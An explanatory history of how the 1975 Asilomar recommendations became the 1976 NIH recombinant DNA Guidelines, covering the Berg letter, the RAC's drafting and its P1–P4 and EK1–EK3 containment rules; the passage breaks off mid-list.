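# From Asilomar to the 1976 NIH Guidelines and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

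## What was the NIH asked to do, and what did Asilomar recommend?

On 23 June 1976 the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds and carries out biomedical research, issued safety rules for laboratory work with recombinant DNA. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA segments from different sources outside a living cell, and it can replicate once it enters a host cell. The rules, usually called the 1976 Guidelines, prohibited some experiments in NIH-funded laboratories and set precautions for the rest. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a group of scientists, wrote the drafts. NIH had set up the committee in October 1974, after eleven biologists asked for it in a public letter. It started from the recommendations of an international conference held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California.

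### Cutting, joining and copying DNA

DNA is shaped like a twisted ladder, and the order of the chemical bases that form its rungs is a code. A gene is a stretch of the ladder that codes for one protein. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (NIH, 1976) describes how experimenters combine DNA from two kinds of cell. They extract the DNA and cut it with bacterial enzymes called restriction endonucleases. One such enzyme, EcoRI, came from Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory in 1972. It leaves "sticky" ends, whose bases pair with those of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, so fragments of toad and bacterial DNA will join when mixed.

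One of the two DNAs is the vector, which carries the foreign piece into a cell, called the host. The vector is usually a virus or a plasmid. A plasmid is a small, typically circular DNA molecule that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. As the host divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own. The experimenter then picks out the cells that hold the piece of interest and grows them into a clone, a population of identical cells. By the summer of 1974, researchers had put toad DNA into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied it stably and made RNA from it. They had also inserted fruit-fly DNA into plasmids and bacterial viruses.

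*E. coli* was the obvious host because geneticists knew it so well, especially the laboratory strain K-12, which descends from a culture taken from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. It also caused worry because other strains live in the human intestine and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. A bacterium with an added toxin gene might poison the person carrying it. A gene for antibiotic resistance might pass to a disease-causing bacterium and make it harder to treat, and natural gene transfer had already spread resistance widely over the previous twenty years. Genes from a tumour virus might spread from person to person in gut bacteria and raise the incidence of cancer.

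As late as September 1976, NIH knew of no case in which the recombinant DNA technique had created a hazardous agent. It also gave reasons to expect that most altered bacteria would do badly outside the laboratory, since foreign genes are usually a burden. NIH calculated that if an altered strain started as 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural counterpart, it would fall to one part in a million after 207 generations, or a little over eight days at one hour per generation. Genes for drug resistance are the exception, because they can help the bacteria carrying them survive. Biologists also did not know whether bacteria could make the proteins that animal genes code for. The first hint that a gene from a more complex organism might work in *E. coli* came from yeast.

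### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

Biologists argued about one such experiment privately before the debate became public. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned him to object to putting DNA from such a virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and shelved that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson was the NIH director who later issued the Guidelines, so he was both well informed and an interested party.

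The wider alarm dates from the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, held in New Hampshire on 11–15 June 1973. Boyer told the audience that his group and Stanley Cohen's at Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. With half a day of the meeting left, the participants still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to look into the hazards. In their letter to the academies, the conference's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a study committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines".

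The Academy turned to Berg. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. The meeting led to Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), commonly known as the Berg letter, which appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures. It contained four requests.

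The signers first asked scientists everywhere to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. Type 1 covered making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that those strains lacked, or that combined resistances to clinically useful drugs in ways not found in nature. Type 2 covered linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that replicates on its own. The signers' second, milder request was for researchers to weigh carefully any plan to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial vectors, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in RNA tumour viruses.

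The third request went to the director of NIH, who was to consider at once setting up an advisory committee with three tasks:

1. overseeing an experimental programme to evaluate the biological and ecological hazards of these molecules;
2. developing procedures to minimise their spread within human and other populations;
3. devising guidelines for investigators who work with potentially hazardous recombinant DNA.

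Finally, the signers wanted an international meeting early in 1975 to review the science and discuss how to handle the hazards.

The letter's signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that the pause would delay worthwhile experiments and perhaps end some of them. The letter included no way to check who complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* nonetheless calls the moratorium "universally observed". That is a strong claim without any monitoring, but there is good evidence that some researchers took the pause seriously. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, sent the signers a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun.

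### The committee that NIH set up

NIH established the Recombinant DNA Molecule Program Advisory Committee, later renamed the RAC, on 7 October 1974, less than eleven weeks after the letter appeared in *Science*. This was four months before Asilomar, although the committee's first important act was to adopt the conference's recommendations. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) also dates its creation to October 1974, and a footnote in the published Asilomar statement cites the committee as one of the national bodies already working on codes of practice.

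The charter closely followed the letter, with much of it in the signers' own words. It covered a programme for evaluating hazards, procedures to minimise spread, and guidelines for investigators. The important change was that the signers had wanted the committee to oversee the hazard experiments, but under the charter it would advise on a programme for them. It advised the NIH director and two officials above the director, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare and the Assistant Secretary for Health. The committee could write guidelines but had no power to issue them.

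DeWitt Stetten, NIH's Deputy Director for Science according to the National Library of Medicine's *NIH Director's Advisory Committee meets to discuss recombinant DNA guidelines* (1977), took the chair. Eleven other members were on the roster at the first meeting:

- Edward Adelberg (Yale)
- Ernest Chu (Michigan)
- Roy Curtiss (Alabama)
- James Darnell (Rockefeller)
- Stanley Falkow (Washington)
- Donald Helinski (San Diego)
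- David Hogness (Stanford)
- John Littlefield (Johns Hopkins Hospital)
- Jane Setlow (Brookhaven National Laboratory)
- Waclaw Szybalski (Wisconsin)
- Charles Thomas (Harvard Medical School)

William Gartland of NIH was executive secretary. All the members were scientists, which soon drew objections. Several also had a direct stake in the outcome, because they would have to work under the rules NIH had asked them to write. Hogness, who was cloning fruit-fly DNA, had signed the Berg letter, and Curtiss had written the 16-page reply to it.

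### What Asilomar recommended

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, with money from NIH and the National Science Foundation. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. After three days of technical papers and arguments over risk, lawyers spent an evening explaining legal liability to the scientists. The organisers drafted a statement overnight and put it to the conference in the morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the Berg letter, and Szybalski of the RAC.

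The organisers revised the statement afterwards, and the Academy approved it in May. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published it in June as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its main recommendation was that most of the work should resume, with safeguards. Every experiment should be designed with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment should be stricter at first, then change as methods improved and estimates of risk shifted. The statement described four levels of containment.

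| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main laboratory measures | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism that, on available information, should be no more dangerous or harder to treat | No mouth pipetting, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing vectors, then safer ones as they appear |
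| Moderate | A real chance of an agent that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure | Appreciably weakened ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

The biological barriers in the right-hand column were the new idea. Ordinary containment relies on walls, cabinets and careful people, and the organisers thought none of these was fully reliable. They considered biological barriers the most significant means of limiting spread. These barriers were a host too delicate to survive in nature and a vector that cannot move to other hosts. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had pushed for this approach at the conference, and a group of specialists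 in the bacterial virus lambda stayed up one night sketching a safer vector.

The organisers acknowledged that sorting experiments into levels took guesswork. Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment, while joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally do so needed at least the low level. The hardest case was the shotgun experiment, in which a researcher clones fragments of an organism's whole DNA without first selecting a known gene, so nobody could say what the fragments held. The organisers reasoned that DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was the most likely to contain viruses that could infect people, so they put it at the moderate level and required weakened hosts and vectors. DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates and simpler organisms could be cloned at the low level with the safest host and vector available, unless the organism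 made a dangerous product.

The pause ended only in part, because researchers were still building the weakened hosts and vectors in early 1975. A laboratory that wanted to clone random pieces of mouse DNA could do so in principle, but it had no approved organism to do it in.

The Asilomar statement deferred the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, the cloning of DNA containing toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres if the recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. The conference loosened the restrictions on animal viruses, which the 1974 pause had covered as a class. Researchers could now insert purified segments of viruses that do not cause tumours into existing vectors under moderate containment.

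The organisers called their recommendations provisional, and the evidence behind these gradings was indeed limited. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British researchers, presented evidence at the conference that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson, who had dealt with real epidemics, asked how many members of the panel on plasmids had handled organisms that cause them, and they admitted to having very little experience. Fredrickson thought the debate had moved too fast for participants to take in the calculations already before them. Only in 1977 did a later meeting conclude that the conversion of K-12 into a dangerous germ was not a serious hazard. The organisers themselves wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside, and that molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments that would settle the question.

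The recommendations were also not binding. The organisers urged individual scientists to use them as a guide until national bodies produced their own codes. The overnight draft, the *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*, did propose an enforcement scheme, in which each university would have a committee to certify the containment level of its laboratories. Grant applicants would attach the certificate, reviewers would check it against the proposed experiment, and doubtful cases would go to the NIH committee or a similar body. The drafters conceded that this would work only if investigators had "reasonable good will". The conference never discussed the scheme, and the organisers left it out of the published statement because it suited mainly American institutions. Instead, they sent an outline of such a scheme to the Academy as an appendix.

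### Interim rules

The RAC first met in San Francisco, immediately after the conference. Fredrickson places the meeting on the day after the final session, which makes it 28 February 1975. Some records give 26 February, but the conference was still in session then. Szybalski, who is on the roster for the RAC's first meeting, also recalled voting at Asilomar on the 27th.

The committee advised NIH to use the Asilomar recommendations as its guidelines until the members had time to write more specific ones, and to start a newsletter for laboratories to share information informally. NIH accepted both proposals. According to Fredrickson, the version that became the interim rules for federally supported laboratories was the provisional statement. That draft had only three levels of containment (low, moderate and high) and would have let researchers clone genes for toxic products at the highest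 level. The version with four levels, which deferred the cloning of toxin genes entirely, did not appear in print until June.

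## How did the recommendations become the June 1976 Guidelines?

The Asilomar recommendations were a stopgap, and the RAC began work on a replacement at its second meeting, in Bethesda, Maryland, on 12–13 May 1975. Members heard a report on containment laboratories and reviewed an NIH plan to fund building and testing the weakened bacteria the new rules would require. They then assigned the drafting to a subcommittee led by the Stanford biochemist David Hogness. Four drafts followed within seven months, and the last went to Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that summer.

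### From Woods Hole to La Jolla

The whole committee reworked the Hogness draft at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, on 18–19 July, and many critical letters followed. Most critics thought the rules too lax and others too strict, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), which reprints Fredrickson's written decision on the final text. Paul Berg wanted stricter rules. About fifty biologists, including Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School, signed a protest that the draft fell below the standards set at Asilomar.

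The RAC read the letters and appointed a new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter, a biophysicist at Evergreen State College who had joined after the first meeting. When the full committee met in La Jolla, California, on 4–5 December, it had three competing texts: Hogness's, the Woods Hole version and Kutter's. The members worked from a "variorum edition" that set the three side by side, line for line. They voted on each item and often added new material. Much of the draft depended on safer hosts and vectors, and an NIH workshop in La Jolla had just concluded that some would soon be ready.

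The committee judged biological hazards by vote. In the introduction to the Guidelines, it conceded that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but that nobody could know them for certain without experimental data, most of which did not exist.

The new rules paired four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) with three levels of biological containment for *E. coli* K-12 (EK1 to EK3), and the higher numbers are stricter. P2 and P3 correspond to the low and moderate levels of the Asilomar statement. Comparing two provisions shows how far the committee had moved since the conference:

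- **Shotgun experiments with primate DNA.** Asilomar had asked for moderate containment and a weakened host. The RAC now wanted P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, unless the DNA came from embryonic or germ-line cells. Nobody had built an EK3 host, and the RAC approved its first EK2 system only in April 1976.
- **DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes with *E. coli*.** Asilomar had asked for at least low containment. The December draft stayed close to that, with P2 and EK1, the weakest biological level.

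Overall, Fredrickson judged the new Guidelines stricter than the Asilomar rules "in many instances". The critics who had found the Woods Hole draft too lax therefore got much of what they wanted.

### The February hearing

Hans Stetten, the RAC's chairman, telephoned Fredrickson from La Jolla to tell him that the country had its rules. Fredrickson recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that Stetten came back to the members deflated and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." Many scientists resented the idea. The NIH director had long had authority to issue guidelines to NIH-funded researchers, and no rule required a hearing or public comment.

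Fredrickson had been director for only two or three months when the matter reached him in the autumn of 1975, and he had barely heard of restriction enzymes. His reasons for holding a hearing were as much political as scientific. He wanted to lower the tension and prepare a defence of his decision, since he was certain to be criticised whatever he decided.

The hearing took place at NIH on 9–10 February 1976, before the Director's Advisory Committee. This standing panel had a wider membership than the RAC, drawn from the social and physical sciences, education and communications as well as biomedicine. For this session Fredrickson also invited former members, other scientists, and consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and members of the public testified. Fredrickson asked the committee whether the proposed guidelines balanced scientists' responsibility to the public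 against their freedom to pursue new knowledge.

Some speakers and letter-writers thought the safety procedures were so exaggerated that they would hold back research for no good reason. Takeshita, in *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules*, reported from Harvard that month that Charles Thomas, who sat on the RAC that had proposed the rules, called them "excessively cautious". Others thought the draft favoured research, and argued that scientists had to show that the danger was minimal and that the benefits far outweighed it. A middle group suspected that the rules were stricter than the evidence justified but accepted them as a compromise. Powledge (1976), in *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidelines*, published in the *New York Times* the following Sunday, described a general feeling that it might be sensible to err on the side of safety.

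Much of this disagreement was about whether bacteria in nature already take up DNA from plants and animals. One side thought that a natural barrier might separate the DNA of bacteria from that of plants and animals, and that biologists were now crossing it. An altered bacterium might outcompete its relatives in the environment, and nobody would be able to remove it. The other side pointed out that gut bacteria live among the DNA of dead intestinal cells and have probably been taking it up for as long as animals have had guts. If bacteria carrying animal DNA could thrive, they argued, someone should have found them by now.

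Fredrickson wrote that "we do not know" which of these was correct. He settled the question as a matter of policy by letting the research proceed under conservative rules. He noted that most public comment also favoured going ahead with caution, as did three European bodies that had looked into the matter independently.

A remark by David Bazelon, a federal appeals judge, stayed with him longest from the hearing. Bazelon said the healthiest course was "to let it all hang out, warts and all", because rules the public did not accept would be worthless.

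### What went back to the RAC, and who settled it

Fredrickson went through the testimony and the letters that followed, picked out several disputed points, and asked the RAC to reconsider them at its meeting of 1–2 April 1976. He also brought in expertise the RAC lacked. Emmett Barkley, who ran research safety at the National Cancer Institute, convened safety and health experts to revise the sections on physical containment and on who was responsible for what. Plant specialists met alongside the RAC to revise the rules on plants.

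NIH published Fredrickson's decision as a preamble to the Guidelines. In it, he takes the objections one at a time and rules on each, so readers can see who settled most of the main points.

| Provision | December 1975 draft | June 1976 Guidelines | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release into the environment | Allowed once tests left no reasonable doubt of safety | Banned for the present | Fredrickson |
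| DNA from bacteria not known to exchange genes with *E. coli* | P2 with EK1 | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 | The RAC; Fredrickson accepted |
| Plant DNA cloned in K-12 | EK2 | EK1 | The plant specialists; the RAC and Fredrickson accepted |
| SV40 as a vector | Allowed | Allowed, with an added condition | The RAC, with one dissent; Fredrickson accepted |
| Local committees choosing containment levels | Not their responsibility | Neither required nor forbidden | Fredrickson |

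The ban on release began with a complaint from Roy Curtiss, the Alabama geneticist on the RAC, that the draft was too vague about the tests required before a release. He also wanted some form of review. Fredrickson went further and banned release altogether. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would soon produce an organism that everybody agreed was worth releasing, and he expected to change the rule when one came along, probably in agriculture. Curtiss also pointed out that the ban on cloning genes for powerful toxins gave only microbial examples, and the RAC agreed to add insect and snake venoms.

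The RAC accepted the critics' reasoning about bacterial DNA. Laboratory work is unlikely to create a new combination of genes from two species that already exchange genes in nature, but it may well do so with species that don't. Bacterial genes are also likely to work in another bacterium, so the new host might make the foreign proteins. The committee therefore raised the containment requirement by one level and let researchers choose between stricter physical containment in the laboratory and stricter biological containment through the host organism.

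Some commentators wanted the ban on spreading antibiotic resistance to cover every antibiotic, whether or not doctors or farmers used it. The RAC kept the narrower purpose of protecting drugs that control disease, and stated explicitly that these included veterinary drugs. The final text also dropped two passages from the draft that had seemed to contradict the ban by letting researchers extend the resistance of *E. coli*. The ban did not in fact apply to *E. coli*, because it can naturally acquire resistance to every antibiotic known to act against it.

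The closest recorded vote was on cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs and fish. The RAC agreed on P2 with EK2 for their DNA in general, and on P3 with EK2 if the species makes a potent toxin. The members split over whether DNA from embryos or germ-line cells should need only EK1. Embryonic tissue from primates could reasonably be treated more leniently because it is less likely than adult tissue to have picked up viruses. Supporters of EK1 thought the same distinction held for cold-blooded animals. Opponents replied that viruses were not the central worry with these animals, so the source tissue should make no difference.

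Hogness submitted a statement in favour of lower containment, based on how closely the DNA of different animals matches human DNA. The closer the match, the more likely a stray fragment is to insert itself into human chromosomes. Human DNA closely matches that of other primates. The match between primates and other mammals is much weaker, and the match between primates and birds is weaker still but detectable. Researchers had found no significant match between primates and cold-blooded vertebrates. The committee voted 8 to 4 for the lower level, and Fredrickson accepted the result.

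Insects were a different concern because they carry agents that cause human disease. The RAC answered that the insect-borne viruses known to infect people have genes made of RNA and do not reproduce through a DNA copy. The Guidelines nonetheless require researchers to breed any insect in the laboratory for at least ten generations before using its DNA.

The use of animal viruses as vectors drew more comment than any other issue, especially the use of SV40, the monkey virus in Berg's abandoned experiment. Some commentators wanted a complete ban. SV40 grows in human cells, and many people had accidentally received it in vaccines made from monkey kidney cells. Fredrickson interpreted the same facts more reassuringly, arguing that nobody had shown that the virus caused disease in humans, despite an intensive search, and that biologists knew it well enough to handle it safely.

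The RAC reconsidered the matter and judged its conditions adequate, with one member dissenting. Researchers had to work at P4, or at P3 if they met a list of strict conditions, and could use only defective virus that cannot multiply by itself. The committee added a requirement that the defective virus, together with the helper virus it needs, must not multiply significantly more efficiently in human cells than ordinary SV40 does.

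Fredrickson was more willing to overrule the scientists on supervision than on biology. The December draft said that an institution's biohazards committee was not responsible for deciding what containment a project needed. Several commentators wanted to give the committee that responsibility. The RAC objected, arguing that NIH's grant reviewers would make these decisions nationally and apply the same standard everywhere. Fredrickson declined to impose the duty but deleted the sentence that ruled it out, which left each institution free to choose. The RAC also suggested that local committees need not inspect P1 laboratories, the lowest containment level, but NIH insisted that they inspect all of them.

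In his later history, Fredrickson recalled that the changes after the hearing mainly added administrative structure and that some of the "shoulds" became "shalls". This fairly describes most of the rewriting, but it understates the importance of the ban on release and the stricter rule for bacterial DNA, both of which changed what a laboratory could do.

### Researchers writing their own rules

Critics continued to object that RAC members had a stake in the rules they were writing. At the hearing and afterwards, several commentators proposed dividing the work between a public policy committee and a technical committee that would include scientists who did no recombinant DNA research. One critic went further in a paper printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), arguing that because the public as a whole ran the main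 risks, the decision to proceed had to be a public one and only benefits to the public could justify it.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to NIH as the regulator. He thought an agency that paid for most of the research had an irreconcilable conflict of interest in regulating it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He also thought NIH regulation would encroach on the freedom of scientific inquiry.

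Fredrickson replied that the process had been open, since NIH had announced both committees' meetings in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and reporters had attended them all. He also adopted a version of the two-committee proposal. The RAC would remain the technical body, and the Director's Advisory Committee would continue to review its work from the standpoint of public policy. He insisted on keeping active researchers on the RAC because he thought nobody else had the expertise to write sound rules, but he promised to include members from other scientific fields.

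The third part was a change in the RAC's membership, which the committee had recommended. Emmette Redford, a professor of government at the University of Texas, became its first non-scientist, and NIH was considering an ethicist. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists fourteen members as of 1 July 1976, not counting the executive secretary. They were Redford and thirteen scientists, including Hogness, Curtiss and most of the original committee.

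This answered the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about power. Outsiders could watch the RAC and criticise it, and their criticism demonstrably changed the text. But the outsiders' committee only advised, and it reviewed a draft the scientists had already finished. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who took part in the public review and later served three terms on the RAC, still thought the arrangement had worked reasonably well. He did acknowledge, in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, that there were good theoretical arguments for separating oversight from funding.

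It is harder to show that self-interest made the rules lax. The committee voted for lower containment in some cases, but it also raised containment when the critics had a good argument, and it kept demanding weakened hosts that its own members did not yet have. Fredrickson later thought the real problem was that the molecular biologists had not involved enough specialists in infectious disease, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. Those specialists would probably have argued for looser rules.

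### Guidelines first, environmental review second

The Guidelines took effect on their release on 23 June 1976, while an assessment of their environmental effects was still under way, as NIH (1976) announced in its press release. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the assessment to come first. Before a federal agency acts, it must determine whether the action will significantly affect the environment and, if so, publish an impact statement. NIH accepted that issuing the Guidelines might have such an effect. Fredrickson had known since the spring that releasing them before the assessment was finished could expose the agency to a charge of breaking the law.

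Fredrickson went ahead because he thought waiting would be more dangerous. The department's procedure for an impact statement could take years, and the interim Asilomar rules were often weaker than the new ones, so every month of delay would leave laboratories working with less protection. NIH also argued that scientists outside its control, in the United States and abroad, would be more likely to adopt the Guidelines if they came out promptly. Fredrickson later added that researchers were feeling less bound by the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar, and that opponents in several towns were threatening to seek local rules or bans if no federal standard appeared.

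The case is strong if the choice was between the new rules and the old ones, but weaker for people who wanted the government to consider stopping the research. The draft impact statement, published in the *Federal Register* on 9 September, listed an end to NIH funding for all recombinant DNA experiments among the alternatives, but NIH had already decided against it by then. Fredrickson answered that writing the Guidelines had been "in large part tantamount" to an environmental assessment, because the committees had already weighed the hazards and the alternatives.

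In the draft statement, NIH acknowledged that little evidence supported this. It wrote that its confidence in the Guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", who believed that harmful organisms were very unlikely to escape and that an escape would probably do no serious damage. NIH also accepted that some recombinant organisms might well escape, and that it had to count even a remote chance of severe injury as an environmental impact.

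The public had until 18 October 1976 to comment, and the final statement appeared in October 1977. By then opponents had gone to court. In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to halt all recombinant DNA research, and a separate suit, *Mack v. Califano*, tried to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the risks. The government used the final statement in its defence in the second case. In March 1978 the court found that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences of the research, and refused to stop the experiment.

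## What did the Guidelines forbid, permit and require in the laboratory?

The 1976 Guidelines banned six kinds of experiment. Most others received two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the host and vector. A permitted experiment also had to promise knowledge or benefits that researchers could not readily get by conventional methods.

### Prohibited experiments

Singer lists the six prohibitions:

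1. cloning DNA from dangerous pathogens, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk;
2. deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin, diphtheria toxin and snake venom;
3. using DNA from plant pathogens in ways likely to make a plant disease more severe or spread it to new species;
4. deliberately releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA;
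5. giving a microorganism a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a drug less useful in medicine or agriculture;
6. growing more than 10 litres of culture when the recombinant DNA is known to make a harmful product.

"Dangerous" in the first ban meant agents in classes 3 to 5 on a scale kept by the Center for Disease Control. Class 3 included the bacterium *Brucella*, class 4 included smallpox and Lassa virus, and class 5 covered agents of foreign animal diseases that US law barred from the country. DNA from class 2 agents, such as *Salmonella* and the measles virus, was allowed under stricter containment. The first ban also covered cells known to be infected with a prohibited agent.

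The RAC could waive the 10-litre limit for a particular experiment of direct benefit to society if the laboratory had suitable equipment. The limit did not apply to cultures whose products were thought harmless.

The Guidelines deferred the banned experiments because of how much damage they could do if containment failed, even though the best laboratories and the weakest bacteria might well have contained them. The bans on pathogens, toxins and large cultures came from Asilomar. The ban on spreading drug resistance revived part of the pause called for in the Berg letter, and the other two bans were new.

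The list contained no ban on weapons research. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had advised in July 1975 that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons. The RAC gave the same reason when it declined to add a ban in June 1982, according to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

### Four kinds of laboratory

Visitors could enter a P1 laboratory from the corridor, and people inside could work at open benches in their ordinary clothes. The Guidelines discouraged sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth but allowed it.

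A P2 laboratory looked much the same, but during experiments it was closed to children under 12 and to anyone who had not been told about the hazards. Staff wore laboratory coats, used mechanical pipettes, and did not eat or smoke in the work area. They used a safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure with filters, to run blenders and other machines that produce a lot of fine droplets.

A P3 laboratory had a biohazard sign on the door and lay behind an air lock, a locker room or a corridor with controlled access. Air flowed inward from the corridor, which helped keep stray organisms out of the rest of the building. Staff wore gloves and solid-front or wrap-around gowns, because the Guidelines ruled out coats that button down the front. They handled every open vessel inside a safety cabinet, which NIH estimated could cut exposure by a factor of 10,000, though poor technique or a badly placed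 cabinet would reduce the benefit. An older building without the right airflow could still qualify if staff did the work in a closed cabinet with attached gloves.

P4 required a separate building, or a sealed-off part of one, like those designed for the most dangerous germs. Staff changed all their clothes, including underwear, on the way in and showered on the way out. They worked through gloves fixed to gas-tight cabinets. Waste left through a steam steriliser with a door at each end, and the facility treated its liquid waste and exhaust air.

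At every level, the scientist in charge had to train the staff, explain the hazards and prepare an emergency plan. The Guidelines concentrated on laboratory workers because they were the most likely to become infected and to carry an organism outside. NIH cited a review of 36 laboratory outbreaks between 1925 and 1975, with more than 1,000 infections. Everyone infected had some connection to the laboratory or its building, even though almost all the outbreaks happened where nobody had made a serious effort to control air and waste. This is good evidence about known germs, but it is less reassuring about an organism carrying cancer-causing DNA, because NIH accepted that the effects of such an organism might not show for many years.

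### Three grades of weakened bacteria

EK1 was the ordinary K-12 strain with existing vectors. The permitted plasmids could not transfer to other bacteria without the help of a second plasmid. K-12 does not usually settle in the human gut, but it can pass through alive and might transfer a plasmid on the way. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which prints parts of the draft with reviewers' comments, cites feeding studies on this point. In calves given antibiotics, the estimated frequency of such a transfer was at most one in 10 billion per calf per day. People who swallowed up to 100 billion particles of the bacterial virus lambda had no detectable virus in their faeces.

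The draft cautioned against generalising from these studies because the result depends on which other bacteria live in the gut. Antibiotics can remove the bacteria that compete with K-12, so the draft told people taking antibiotics not to work with K-12 until seven days after treatment.

EK2 required laboratory evidence that the cloned DNA had no more than a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside specially designed conditions. One suggested test mixed three strains: a bacterium that readily passes on plasmids, the weakened host, and a possible recipient. The host's vector carried an easily tracked gene, such as one for ampicillin resistance. The experimenter left out two nutrients that the weakened host could not make and tracked the gene over time in all three strains. The draft also suggested measuring how long the host survived in water or in a dried spill on the bench.

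By January 1977, nine months after the RAC approved its first EK2 system, researchers could use the host strain χ1776 with either of two plasmids, or one modified form of lambda. Fredrickson warned that bacteria this weak might grow poorly even in the laboratory, and that some important research might be impossible with them.

EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments. Nobody had submitted one by January 1977. The RAC had declined to specify the tests because it thought an EK3 system was too far off.

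### Matching the experiment to the containment

The strictest rules for K-12 applied to shotgun experiments. The table gives the minimum for each source of DNA.

| Source of DNA | Usual requirement | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 + EK2, or P3 + EK3 | Embryonic or germ-line cells: P3 + EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 + EK2 | None |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 + EK2 | Embryonic or germ-line cells: P2 + EK1; species with a potent toxin: P3 + EK2 |
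| Invertebrates, fungi and other simpler organisms | P2 + EK1 | Species that cause or carry disease, or make a potent toxin: P3 + EK2 |
| Plants | P2 + EK1 | Plants that carry a pathogen or make a dangerous product: P3 + EK2 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 | Disease-causing species: P2 + EK1 or EK2 |
| Harmless bacteria that do not | P2 + EK2, or P3 + EK1 | Disease-causing species: P3 + EK2 |

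NIH had two main reasons for treating DNA from animals closer to humans as riskier. First, a protein similar to a human one is more likely to act on the human body. If a bacterium acquired a working insulin gene and escaped, for example, it might make insulin in somebody's gut. The second reason, which NIH considered more concrete, was the Asilomar organisers' worry that a shotgun experiment could copy the DNA of hidden viruses without anyone noticing. Hogness's argument about matching DNA sequences also supported treating DNA from closer relatives as riskier. For bacteria, the RAC looked instead at whether they already exchange genes with *E. coli*.

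The committee could use these arguments to rank the risks sensibly, but not to estimate how large any of them was. It was still unknown whether *E. coli* could use animal genes at all, and if it could not, the insulin example would be much weaker.

Suppose that in July 1976 a researcher wanted to clone random fragments of DNA from adult human tissue. The P3 option was unavailable because it required an EK3 host, so the work had to take place in a P4 laboratory with the newly approved EK2 system. The researcher had two ways to lower the requirement at the outset:

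- **Use embryonic tissue.** This allowed P3 with EK2.
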